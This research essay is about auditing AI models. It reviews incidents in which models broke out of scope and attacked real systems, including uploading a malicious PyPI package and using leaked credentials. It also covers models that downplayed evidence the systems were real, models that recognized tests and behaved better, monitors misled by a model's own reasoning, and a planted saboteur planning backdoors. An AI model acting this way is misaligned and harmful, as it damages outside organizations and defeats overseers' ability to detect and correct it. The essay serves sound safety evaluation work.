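They tested nine versions of the summary, with 0 to 16 clarifications in steps of two, and ran each version 25 times, for up to 50 turns per run. Another model judged whether Mythos 5 had continued the attack, counting preparation as continuing. Separately, they gave Mythos 5 the same summaries and asked directly whether attacking would harm a real person.

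About four of the clarifications were enough to make Mythos 5 answer, more often than not, that the attack would do harm and was out of scope. Even with all 16, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. If its true rate of continuing were below 89%, the chance of this result would be less than 5%.

The clarifications should have lowered the attack rate if Mythos 5 had attacked only because it took the developer for a simulated character. Its answers show that it could read and use the new information. But a model that answers a direct question correctly may not apply that knowledge during a task. The models that Järviniemi and colleagues tested mentioned possible harm in only 11% to 57% of the runs in which they attacked. One of the researchers' hypotheses is therefore that Mythos 5's alignment training works better for direct questions than for long, difficult tasks.

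An explicit order had much more effect than the facts. With a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" added to the 16 clarifications, Mythos 5 continued in 3 of 25 runs (12%). Its behaviour seems to have depended on whether something plainly forbade the attack, and hardly at all on whom the attack would hurt. The 12% is still worrying, although developers would normally put such an order in the prompt rather than in a summary of earlier work.

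The other hypothesis is motivated reasoning, in which the model reaches whatever conclusion lets it continue. When asked whether the developer was real, Mythos 5 usually cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as evidence of a simulation, although many human programmers keep such files. In 12% of its answers, it cited the date, 2026, as a sign that the environment was artificial. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, all supporting the view that the developer was simulated.

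That one-sidedness is weaker evidence than it looks, because the developer was real and researchers who know the right answer will find more faults in arguments for the wrong one. Mythos 5 also called the developer simulated more and more often as its attack went on, even with all 16 clarifications in place, which is better evidence. A language model reviewed what Mythos 5 had seen during those 25 runs. It found evidence against a link between the developer and the exercise in 18 runs, no evidence either way in 6, and evidence for a link in 1.

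Most of the other models in the main comparison also attacked in situations where they said the attack would harm real people. This result depends partly on how the question was worded. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked only whether the developer was real, they found a clear gap between answers and behaviour in Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5, but not in the others. Claude Opus 5.5 never continued the attack.

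### Similar attacks with different causes

In July 2026, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and reported three similar incidents, in which Claude models had broken into real organizations' systems. The review missed a batch of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic then ran a two-stage search of about 481 million transcripts. A scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million of them, or 1.9%, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

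Finding all four known incidents is only modest evidence that the search is sensitive. A search that caught half of all such incidents would still find all four one time in sixteen, and Anthropic knew about these four when it designed its search.

In all four incidents, the prompt stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. Anthropic at first blamed the mistake, because the models' reasoning regularly described the internet as a simulation and Anthropic assumed that they believed this. It withdrew that explanation in September 2026, in *An Alignment Assessment of Recent Cybersecurity Incidents*, and acknowledged that it should not have relied on the models' statements for such a strong claim.

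The most serious incident again involved Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public collection from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen outside systems installed it. One leaked its access credentials, which Mythos 5 used to enter a security company's database.

Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 could recognize a real system. It showed each result from the incident, in isolation, to separate copies of the model, and they judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. The model was therefore able to recognize such signs, but during the incident it had clearly done so in only about 1% of its actions.

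Next, Anthropic tested whether stronger evidence that the target was real would change what Mythos 5 did. It reran the model from the point where the model was about to commit to the upload, adding evidence such as genuine-looking security certificates. The share of reruns in which the model said its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model acted outside the test environment in about 45% of reruns with or without the added evidence.

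When a tool result included a clear statement that the host was live on the public internet, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by the original route, although in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to upload it. So the model's view of its environment affected its actions, but only when the evidence was unambiguous.

The timing of a reminder also mattered. Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope, and varied the number of turns between it and the model's next risky step.

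| Turns between the reminder and the step | Reruns in which Mythos 5 stopped |
| --- | --- |
| No reminder | 0% |
| 3 | 40% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 0 | 90% |

Anthropic attributes this to momentum: the model's own continued activity overrides the instruction. But the model may give less weight to older text regardless of what follows it. An experiment that replaced the intervening activity with unrelated text could distinguish the two explanations.

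Momentum or distance might also explain why one plain statement stopped Mythos 5 here, while 16 clarifications failed in the AISI replays. Anthropic's statement was in the latest tool result, just before the model chose its next step. The AISI clarifications were scattered through a long summary, and up to 50 turns followed. The incidents and the definitions of an attack also differed, so this is only a plausible explanation.

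Anthropic found only weak evidence that Mythos 5 was hiding what it knew. The model admitted possible harm in 27% of answers when Anthropic described the question as private, compared with 13% otherwise. Anthropic also used a tool that translates the model's internal activity into text. In 44 of the 234 actions where the model's reasoning described the environment as simulated, this text suggested the environment was real. The tool's output can be false, so Anthropic does not treat the result as decisive.

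The other two incidents that Anthropic studied closely looked similar from outside but responded to different changes.

| Model | What it did | Changes that stopped or reduced the attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5 | Uploaded a malicious package | A plain statement that the host was real; a reminder of the scope just before the next step |
| Internal research model | Lost its assigned target and broke into neighbouring systems | A statement in its own reasoning that the target was real; permission to give up |
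| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target | Clues that nobody had authorised the attack |

The research model's target had shut down automatically, which made the task impossible. When Anthropic told the model that it could end a broken task without penalty, it ended the task every time, within four turns of losing the target. Opus 4.7 already recognized that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. A screen that recorded only "attacked an outside system" would group all three cases together, even though telling Opus 4.7 that its target was real would have given it no new information.

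### Why newer models attack less

Replaying one incident can't show how common the behaviour is, so Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models on 100 varied hacking challenges simulated with Petri. Each challenge began with a summary of failed attempts, because such a summary had contributed to the real incident. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason that appeared in its reasoning when it did not.

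| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
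| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 have the same score for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly gave up because the attack looked too difficult, so a more capable model with the same disposition might go through with it. Opus 4.8's score may be too low because the model ran out of space for text in 153 of its 200 runs.

Anthropic's own simulation produced the same ranking of models as AISI's scenarios, but different rates. In Anthropic's simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 about 30%. In AISI's scenarios, the rates for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 were at or below 1%. Neither set of figures is a general rate of misbehaviour, because the tests counted different actions and Anthropic's challenge could only be solved by going outside the permitted scope.

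Anthropic and AISI disagree about why the newer models do better. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic, in its October assessment of the AISI incident, named improved alignment training as a possible contributor, while AISI can't rule out that the models held back because they recognized a test. Anthropic's view has some support from the September investigation, in which adding more alignment exercises to training reduced biased reasoning on an evaluation that Anthropic had kept out of training.

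AISI hypothesised that training may favour models whose reasoning reaches convenient conclusions. In that investigation, Anthropic found biased reasoning in its training transcripts, but such reasoning did not become more common as training went on. This is evidence against the simplest version of the hypothesis, in which the training exercises reward biased reasoning directly. Anthropic did not find a definite root cause.

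### When the model recognizes the test

Järviniemi and colleagues distinguish two kinds of suspicion a model can have, which bias a test in opposite directions. A model that thinks its surroundings are simulated may attack more freely than it would in reality, while one that thinks somebody is testing its alignment may behave better than usual.

Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of its runs on the 100 challenges, but when asked afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified an alignment test 45% of the time. Anthropic's newer models recognized the test much more often. This could greatly affect the scores. For example, if a model attacks in 60% of runs when it suspects nothing and never when it suspects a test, an increase in suspicion from 2% to 90% of runs would lower the measured attack rate from 59% to 6% without making the model any safer.

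Counting written suspicions may also understate the problem, because a model can recognize a test without writing this down. Auditors can detect unwritten recognition by reading the model's internal activity, as in the Mythos 5.2 audit. They could also try to suppress the recognition by steering and see whether the attacks return, though strong steering can distort behaviour in other ways.

Suspicion that everything is simulated is most common in GPT-6 Astra, which stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore left the model out of their main analysis of the replayed incident. Its 32% on the 100 challenges may also overstate what it would do on the real internet.

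Auditors can't discard a run just because the model calls its environment fake, since models also do this in real use. OpenAI's 2026 system card addendum for GPT-6.1 Sol, which Järviniemi and colleagues cite, reports such remarks in 0.76% of internal traffic. In the real incidents, models said that real targets were simulated and attacked them. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators count misbehaviour as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation.

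Evaluation awareness can also spoil an intervention experiment. Comparing two versions of a scenario normally cancels any bias that affects both equally. But an emphatic note that a developer is real and off limits may look like part of an alignment test. If attacks then become rarer, the cause could be the information in the note or the model's suspicion that it is being tested.

This problem probably doesn't affect the main result for Mythos 5, because suspecting an alignment test should have made the model attack less, and its attack rate didn't fall. The model also rarely questioned whether its tool results were simulated (9% of replays). The drop to 12% after the "DO NOT ATTACK" section is harder to interpret, because such a blunt warning could have made the model suspect a test as well as forbidding the attack.

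### Independent checks

Before release, Anthropic rated Mythos 5 as roughly comparable to Opus 4.8 in behaviour tests. But the two models differ widely on AISI's 100 challenges, even allowing for the runs that Opus 4.8 could not finish. Anthropic acknowledges that its audit gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe. It had never run a hacking exercise that gave mixed signs of being real and had no permitted solution.

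A good score on one test is also weak evidence about other kinds of misbehaviour. UK AISI ran tests that place a model partway through an act of sabotage and measure whether it continues. Claude Mythos Preview continued 7% of the time and Opus 4.7 never did. Yet Opus 4.7 attacked a real company in four runs of Anthropic's hacking exercise. The results are consistent because Opus 4.7 was recklessly pursuing its assigned task in those runs, whereas sabotage means working against the task.

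Anthropic has added a hacking exercise with no permitted solution to its pre-release tests. The test will be less informative if developers train models on cases that resemble it. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) trained older Claude models on cases close to a test of misbehaviour. The models improved on that test but not on separate audits. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas worked better, and cut the model's own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. To check whether training has removed a cause of misbehaviour, an auditor therefore needs a measure that was not used to design the training.

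Monitoring needs similar checks. When Anthropic tested its monitors on the incident transcripts, the new live monitors reliably caught this kind of behaviour. But a monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the fact would have missed the PyPI attack, because Mythos 5's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. So a second stage that relies on the model's own account can repeat the model's mistake.

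*Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, October 2026) examines Anthropic's wider argument that, as of July, its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophe. The best guess of METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, was that Anthropic is right, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause such harm. METR gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

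METR considered the report far from adequate to confidently rule out misalignment, and doubted that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. If the risk is low mainly because the models' capabilities are limited, that reason will weaken as models become more capable, even if their alignment stays the same.

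## How an audit should divide its effort

Anthropic's pre-release audit of Mythos 5 had no scenario like those in which the model later attacked real systems. A broader search might have prevented that omission. Anthropic's first explanation of such attacks was also wrong, and earlier intervention experiments might have prevented that error. An auditor with a fixed budget has to trade broader searching against earlier experiments.

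The genetic and AI studies agree on several points relevant to this choice. A screen should let many candidates through, because those it rejects are not tested again and first measurements rank candidates poorly, as the scan of GPT-4o's features showed. Candidates that pass need to be tested on new data, because the winner's curse inflates their first results, as it did in the papers that Palmer and Pe'er studied. Even if a link replicates, its explanation may be wrong, as geneticists learned from *FTO* and as Guo and colleagues showed for a model's internal features.

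Geneticists wait until an association has replicated before starting laboratory work, which is slow and expensive. With a language model, there is less reason to wait, because an intervention can be as simple as changing one line and running the scenario again. Geneticists also compare averages over thousands of people, but in an AI audit average scores can miss a saboteur, as they did with two of the three that Anthropic planted.

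### A budget of 20,000 transcripts

Suppose an auditor has 1,000 scenarios and a budget of 20,000 transcripts. In 990 scenarios the model behaves well, but the judge wrongly flags 2% of runs. In the other 10, the model sometimes misbehaves, and the judge flags 20% of runs. Assume that runs are independent and that every transcript uses the same amount of the budget.

The auditor first runs each scenario ten times, which uses half the budget. A bad scenario raises no alarm in ten runs with probability 0.8¹⁰, or 0.107, so about 8.9 of the 10 bad scenarios raise at least one. A harmless scenario raises no alarm with probability 0.98¹⁰, or 0.817, so about 181 harmless scenarios also raise at least one. Keeping only the scenarios with two or more alarms, an observed rate of at least 20%, still leaves about 16 harmless scenarios and only about 6 bad ones.

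The auditor then runs each of the 190 scenarios with at least one alarm 52 more times and counts only the new alarms. These average 10.4 for a bad scenario and 1 for a harmless one. If the auditor requires at least six, a bad scenario passes 96% of the time and a harmless one 0.06% of the time. On average, the audit finds about 8.6 of the 10 bad scenarios and wrongly flags 0.1 harmless ones.

The table compares this with two other ways to spend the same budget. It also varies the alarm rate assumed in the bad scenarios.

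| Design | False finds expected | Found if the bad rate is 20% | Found if it is 10% | Found if it is 5% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Run all 1,000 scenarios 20 times; require five alarms | 0.04 | 3.7 | 0.4 | 0.03 |
| Ten runs each; carry forward scenarios with one alarm or more; 52 new runs; require six new alarms | 0.1 | 8.6 | 2.7 | 0.2 |
| Ten runs each; carry forward only scenarios with two alarms or more; divide the other 10,000 runs among them | Under 0.1 | 6.2 | 2.6 | 0.8 |

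The single-stage design does badly because it spends most of its runs on scenarios that have shown no sign of trouble. Lowering its threshold to four alarms raises the yield from 3.7 to 5.9, but also raises false finds to 0.6. The stricter screen can find at most 6.2, because the other bad scenarios never reach the second stage.

At a bad rate of 5%, the stricter screen does better than the generous one. It leaves only about 17 scenarios, so each gets nearly 600 new runs, enough to tell 5% from 2%. With 52 runs each, the two rates are hard to tell apart. A generous screen therefore works well only if the second stage has enough runs to measure each scenario that passes. None of the three designs handles weak effects well.

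The even split between the stages is close to the best for the 20% case. With five first-stage runs per scenario, the audit can find at most 6.7 bad scenarios, and with twelve it finds about 8.0 because fewer runs remain for the second stage. Joint analysis, which pools the runs from both stages, more than doubled the power in Skol and colleagues' genetic example. It helps little here because 52 of the 62 runs on each surviving scenario are already in the second stage. Pooling all 62 and requiring seven alarms finds 8.8 bad scenarios, with 0.2 false finds.

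*Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (Broadwater and Broadwater, 2026) reports the closest real experiment. Two small open models answered 5,694 prompts from AIRBench, a safety benchmark, first five times per prompt and then, in a separate run, 150 times per prompt. For one of them, Qwen 2.5 7B, the share of unsafe replies barely changed, from 7.50% to 7.54%, but the number of prompts with at least one unsafe reply doubled, from 771 to 1,554. Of the 4,923 prompts that produced no unsafe replies in the first run, 790 produced at least one in the longer run.

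They also trained a classifier on the text of the prompts and the results of the first five runs, to rank which clean-looking prompts an auditor should run again. The top tenth contained 25% of Qwen's hidden failures and 19% of those of the other model, Gemma 3n E4B, while a random tenth would be expected to contain 10%. Ranking prompts by their similarity to prompts that had already failed worked almost as well for both models.

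The judge is a weak point in this experiment. It agreed with one of the researchers on 80% of the 200 replies they both scored, and about a fifth of the replies it flagged were false positives. A prompt counted as a hidden failure if the judge flagged even one of its 150 replies, so some of the 790 may be the judge's mistakes. Broadwater and Broadwater also warn that a low rank doesn't show a prompt is safe. The failures they studied were harmful answers to benchmark prompts, so the experiment supports the two-stage design but doesn't show that it finds hidden objectives.

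### When to pay for an experiment on causes

Fresh runs protect against chance alarms, but they don't show why an alarm occurs. Suppose ten of the harmless scenarios contain a phrase that makes the judge raise an alarm in 20% of runs, even though the model does nothing wrong. The two-stage design would confirm about 8.6 of these as well, so half of its confirmed cases would be false. Even when the misbehaviour is real, counting alarms doesn't show what triggers it.

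The case for studying causes first is strongest after an incident, when the auditor already has one serious lead that is known to be real. In the replayed incidents, three attacks looked alike from the outside, but different changes stopped each one. Applying the same fix to all three would probably have left at least one cause in place.

An auditor needs a lead to know what to intervene on. *Differential Auditing for Undesired Behavior* describes games in which one team trained two similar models, one with a hidden harmful behaviour, and another team tried to identify which model had it. In the rounds with language models, effective methods needed some hint about where the behaviour lay. An auditor of a new model has to get that hint from a broad screen.

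An auditor can calculate when an experiment is worth more than further searching. Let *p* be the probability that the auditor's favourite explanation is right, and *a* the probability of having the right one after the experiment. Let *L* be the harm if the developer fixes the wrong cause and the misbehaviour continues. The experiment then reduces expected harm by (*a* − *p*)*L*.

The same money could pay for more transcripts. Let *e* be the number of extra bad scenarios they would reveal and *L*′ the harm from a typical one. The developer would fix each of these on a best guess, which is right with probability *p*′. The experiment is the better choice if

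(*a* − *p*)*L* > *e* *p*′*L*′

In the worked design, 1,000 more transcripts in the second stage would raise the yield by about 0.16 bad scenarios. Suppose an experiment takes as much effort as those transcripts, all the harms are equal, and every lead has four equally likely explanations, so *p* and *p*′ are both 0.25. If the experiment raises the chance of being right to 0.9, the left side is 0.65*L* and the right side is 0.04*L*, so the auditor should experiment. If instead the favourite explanations already have a 90% chance of being right and the experiment would raise that to 95%, the left side is 0.05*L* and the right side is 0.14*L*, so the auditor should keep searching.

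The formula implies four rules, which have not been tested. An experiment is worth more when the suspected behaviour is more severe than a typical find, and when more explanations are still plausible. It is worth less when its price would buy many transcripts. It is worth nothing if the developer would do the same thing whatever the result, such as withdraw the model, because the experiment then prevents no harm. In a real audit, *a* and *p* would be rough guesses.

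The price may be low. To compare alarm rates *f*₁ and *f*₂ with 80% power at the 0.05 level, an auditor needs roughly this many runs of each version of a scenario:

runs per version = 7.84 × [*f*₁(1 − *f*₁) + *f*₂(1 − *f*₂)] / (*f*₁ − *f*₂)²

If removing the true cause lowers the rate from 20% to the background 2%, each version needs about 44 runs. Testing four explanations takes 220 runs, because it requires four altered versions and an unchanged one. Doing this for all of the roughly nine finds in the worked design takes about 1,900 runs, a tenth of the budget. A partial cause takes more runs to detect, because telling 20% from 10% requires about 196 per version. These figures leave out the staff time needed to think of the explanations and write the versions, which may well cost more than the computing.

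### The case for breadth

One reason to spend most of the budget on coverage is that auditors can't follow up on behaviour they never see. OpenAI has tested a very broad screen on its own products. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took the opening parts of real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model and had a new model write the next reply. A grader counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the new model's release, they applied the same grader to real traffic to check their predictions. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations in all.

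For kinds of misbehaviour whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly 92% of the time. The main baseline, a set of difficult prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved, predicted it correctly 54% of the time. The simulation also solves much of the problem of evaluation awareness. When asked directly, a detector model labelled 98.9% to 100% of ordinary test transcripts as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. It labelled simulated conversations as tests at close to the same rate as real ones.

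For GPT-5.4, the simulation did no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. Its worst error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated software and the real product, which more conversations would not fix.

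Even a screen of one million simulated conversations will usually miss very rare events. A catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations, for example, would appear in only about 10% of such screens. In-depth investigation cannot replace broad screening, but an audit also needs methods designed for rare behaviour.

### Behaviours too rare to sample

To have a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour at least once, an auditor needs about 3/*p* runs, where *p* is the behaviour's rate per run. For a rate of one in 10,000, that is 30,000 runs of a single scenario, more than the whole budget in the worked design. Such low rates matter because models are so widely used. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that with more than a billion users running agents, even a one-in-a-billion failure rate can produce many failures.

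Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sample from a version of the model that misbehaves more often, then correct for the change. They make this version by steering the model towards harmful replies. If *q*(*x*) is the probability that the steered model writes reply *x*, *p*(*x*) the probability that the original does, and *h*(*x*) is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 otherwise, then

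estimated rate = average of *h*(*x*) · *p*(*x*) / *q*(*x*) over replies from the steered model

Suppose 10% of the steered model's replies are harmful, and the original model is 1,000 times less likely to write each of them. The original's estimated rate of harmful replies is then 0.1 × 0.001, or one in 10,000. This method, called importance sampling, needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling to reach similar estimates. It works well only if the steered model misbehaves in the same ways as the original. It also requires access to the model's internals and a direction to steer in, so in an audit it would suit a behaviour that someone already suspects.

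Angell and colleagues also measured how much the wording of a request matters. They had another model reword each of 309 harmful requests in 25 ways, without changing the meaning or using tricks to get around the target's safety training. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated rate of harmful replies from the model Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19% with the worst rewording. The winner's curse applies to the worst of 25 estimates, but further sampling confirmed that the rewordings with the highest estimates produced harmful replies sooner. A scenario that looks safe in one wording may therefore be unsafe in another.

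Other methods use milder cases to estimate the rate of severe ones. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, start with random prompts, keep those with the most extreme replies, generate similar prompts, and repeat. If each of three rounds keeps the top 10%, and 30% of the final set reaches the target level, the estimated rate is 0.1³ × 0.3, or 0.0003. They needed as few as 200 evaluations and no access to the model's internals. They tested the method on excessively long and repetitive replies, which a program can score on a continuous scale. A hidden objective may not produce milder cases that lead to the severe ones. The estimated rate also applies only to the artificial set of prompts they defined.

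Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from a small test set to a much larger number of queries. They estimate how likely each query is to produce the behaviour, convert that probability *p* to a score, −log(−log *p*), and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores. They use the line to predict the highest score among many more queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten. The method assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. An audit that uses invented scenarios breaks that assumption, so its results can't be extrapolated to real use in this way.

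### Letting results steer the budget

The worked design fixes all its numbers in advance, but an auditor sees results as they arrive and can change course. Similarly, in genetics, Thomas and colleagues describe a two-stage scan as a set of sequential tests, one per variant, each of which can stop early for "futility" if the variant looks too unpromising.

The same idea reduces the number of transcripts the worked design needs. Suppose the auditor pauses after 26 of the 52 new runs and drops every scenario with at most one new alarm. That removes about 90% of the harmless scenarios and saves about 4,300 transcripts, but loses only about 0.1 of the 8.6 finds. The saved transcripts would be enough for all the intervention experiments above, with about 2,400 left over.

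Under the rates assumed here, the best use of the spare money is to write new scenarios. Putting about 120 of them through the full procedure would find about one more bad scenario, if 1% of them are bad too. Another option is to use a classifier like Broadwater and Broadwater's to pick the most suspicious tenth of the quiet scenarios for more runs. But the quiet scenarios contain only about one bad one, so at Qwen's success rate this would find at most 0.3 more. This split is an inference from invented rates, and nobody has tried it in a real audit.

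More flexible methods choose every run separately. In *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, Kher, Wu and colleagues (2025) estimate how many prompts have a success rate above some threshold. They keep a probability distribution for each prompt's success rate and choose the run that should most reduce their uncertainty. On two benchmarks for AI agents, this took 43% to 44% fewer runs than going through the prompts in turn.

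The method saved no runs on a benchmark of harmful requests when the threshold was a 95% refusal rate. The model refused nearly every prompt more than 95% of the time, so refusal rates were close to the threshold and nearly every prompt needed many runs to classify. With a threshold of 80% or lower, the method saved 54% to 84% of the runs on the same benchmark, so the savings depend on the threshold as well as on the model.

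An audit also has to weigh severity, because deleting a company's data matters more than flattering a user. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026), in *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, tested this approach on 70 tasks for an airline's customer-service agent. They gave each task a severity score from 1, for looking up information, to 5, for an irreversible action. Their method randomly draws a failure rate for each task that is plausible given what is known so far, multiplies it by the task's severity score, and then runs the task with the highest product. The random draw, known as Thompson sampling, gives tasks with few runs a chance to be chosen.

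With 50 runs, the method collected 86% of the severity-weighted failures that a perfect choice of runs could have collected, while running the tasks in a fixed order collected 25%. Two much simpler rules were also tested. Mostly rerunning the tasks with the highest failure rate collected 66%, and favoring the tasks with the highest failure rate multiplied by severity collected 82%. With 700 of the 824 recorded runs, the adaptive methods collected nearly 100% and the fixed order collected 81%.

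These figures overstate the benefit for an audit, because the score counts every failure, including repeated failures of the same task. A method can score well by finding one task that always fails and rerunning it. In an audit, a second failure of the same scenario replicates the first, but a tenth adds little. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury acknowledge that finding more failures doesn't mean finding more kinds of failure. They also warn against treating a scenario with few runs as safe, because it hasn't been properly examined.

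The worked design suggests how much weight to give severity when there isn't enough money to follow up everything. After ten runs, a scenario with two or more alarms has a 28% chance of being bad, compared with 1.6% for one alarm and 0.13% for none. I again infer that a single alarm deserves the same follow-up as two or more if the suspected behaviour is about 18 times as harmful. In practice, this would mean reading every transcript that raises a sabotage alarm, but investigating flattery only when a scenario raises two or more alarms.

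Adaptive methods can create false findings. An auditor who keeps running a scenario until the results look bad, then stops, will overestimate the rate of bad behavior. The auditor should set the stopping rules beforehand and estimate the rate from runs that weren't used to decide when to stop.

### Where the comparison with genetics breaks down

Geneticists know roughly how much of the common genetic variation a genotyping chip covers, but no such figure exists for scenarios. The 8.6 out of 10 in the worked design therefore refers only to the bad scenarios on the auditor's list. The calculation leaves out any behaviour that none of the 1,000 scenarios can trigger.

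In Anthropic's game with the planted saboteurs, the auditor caught all three but missed some of the clearest evidence because it lay outside the methods used. When Treutlein and colleagues had one saboteur continue the words "The next time I'm deployed," outside any conversation, it wrote that it planned "to sabotage Anthropic by inserting vulnerabilities and backdoors". It therefore makes sense to spend part of a screening budget on different methods as well as on more scenarios.

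A model may behave better when it recognizes a test. Suppose a model would misbehave in 20% of runs, but recognizes half of them as tests and behaves well in those. Its measured rate falls to 10%, and the yield of the main design drops from 8.6 to 2.7. If the model recognized every test, doubling the budget would not help, and the money would be better spent on more realistic scenarios, such as those built from real conversations.

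The remaining difference is that auditors can intervene more easily than geneticists. A geneticist can't return a person to an earlier moment and change one event, and editing a variant in cells takes months. An auditor can restart a model from any point, edit its earlier input or alter its internal activity, and repeat this hundreds of times. If auditors limited interventions as strictly as geneticists limit laboratory work, they would run too few.

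### What counts as a replication cohort

In genetics, replicating a result means testing it in new people. An audit can replicate a result in several ways, each of which checks for a different error. Running the same scenario again can only show that the first result wasn't a fluke of the model's random sampling, so it is closer to measuring the same people twice than to recruiting new ones.

New versions of the scenario, with the same suspected trigger but different names, wording and details, are the nearest equivalent to new people. For a fixed number of runs, it is usually better to use many versions than to repeat a few. If an auditor writes *k* versions and runs each *m* times, the variance of the average alarm rate is

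variance = *B*/*k* + *W*/(*km*)

where *B* is the variance between versions and *W* the variance between runs of the same version. Suppose that half of all possible versions raise an alarm in 40% of runs and the other half never do. With 52 runs, using 52 versions once each gives a standard error of 5.5 percentage points, and using four versions 13 times each gives 11. The results of rewording requests suggest that real differences between versions can be even larger. The auditor should still repeat the original a few times. Otherwise, if the new versions raise no alarms, the original result may have been chance or the rewording may have removed the trigger.

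A second judge checks the scoring for errors. It should be a person or a different model with different instructions, since two copies of the same judge tend to make the same mistakes. Human reading is practical at this stage because the worked design ends with about nine finds, and reading ten alarms from each takes a day or two.

A second team can check for errors in the whole approach, including the first team's choice of scenarios, but it should use its own methods. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) presents methods that UK AISI developed itself, which makes the institute a better check on a company's audit than a team that reruns the company's scenarios. When Anthropic and UK AISI each simulated the Mythos 5 attacks, their rankings of the models agreed but their rates did not, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the rates.

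Training a second model in the same way can help a developer find out why the first one misbehaves. If the second model misbehaves too, the cause probably lies in the data or the training method, and later models will have the same problem. If it behaves well, the first model may have picked up the behaviour by chance, but that model still misbehaves and may be the one the developer plans to release. A second full training run of a large model is far too expensive for most audits, though a developer could repeat only the last, cheaper stages.
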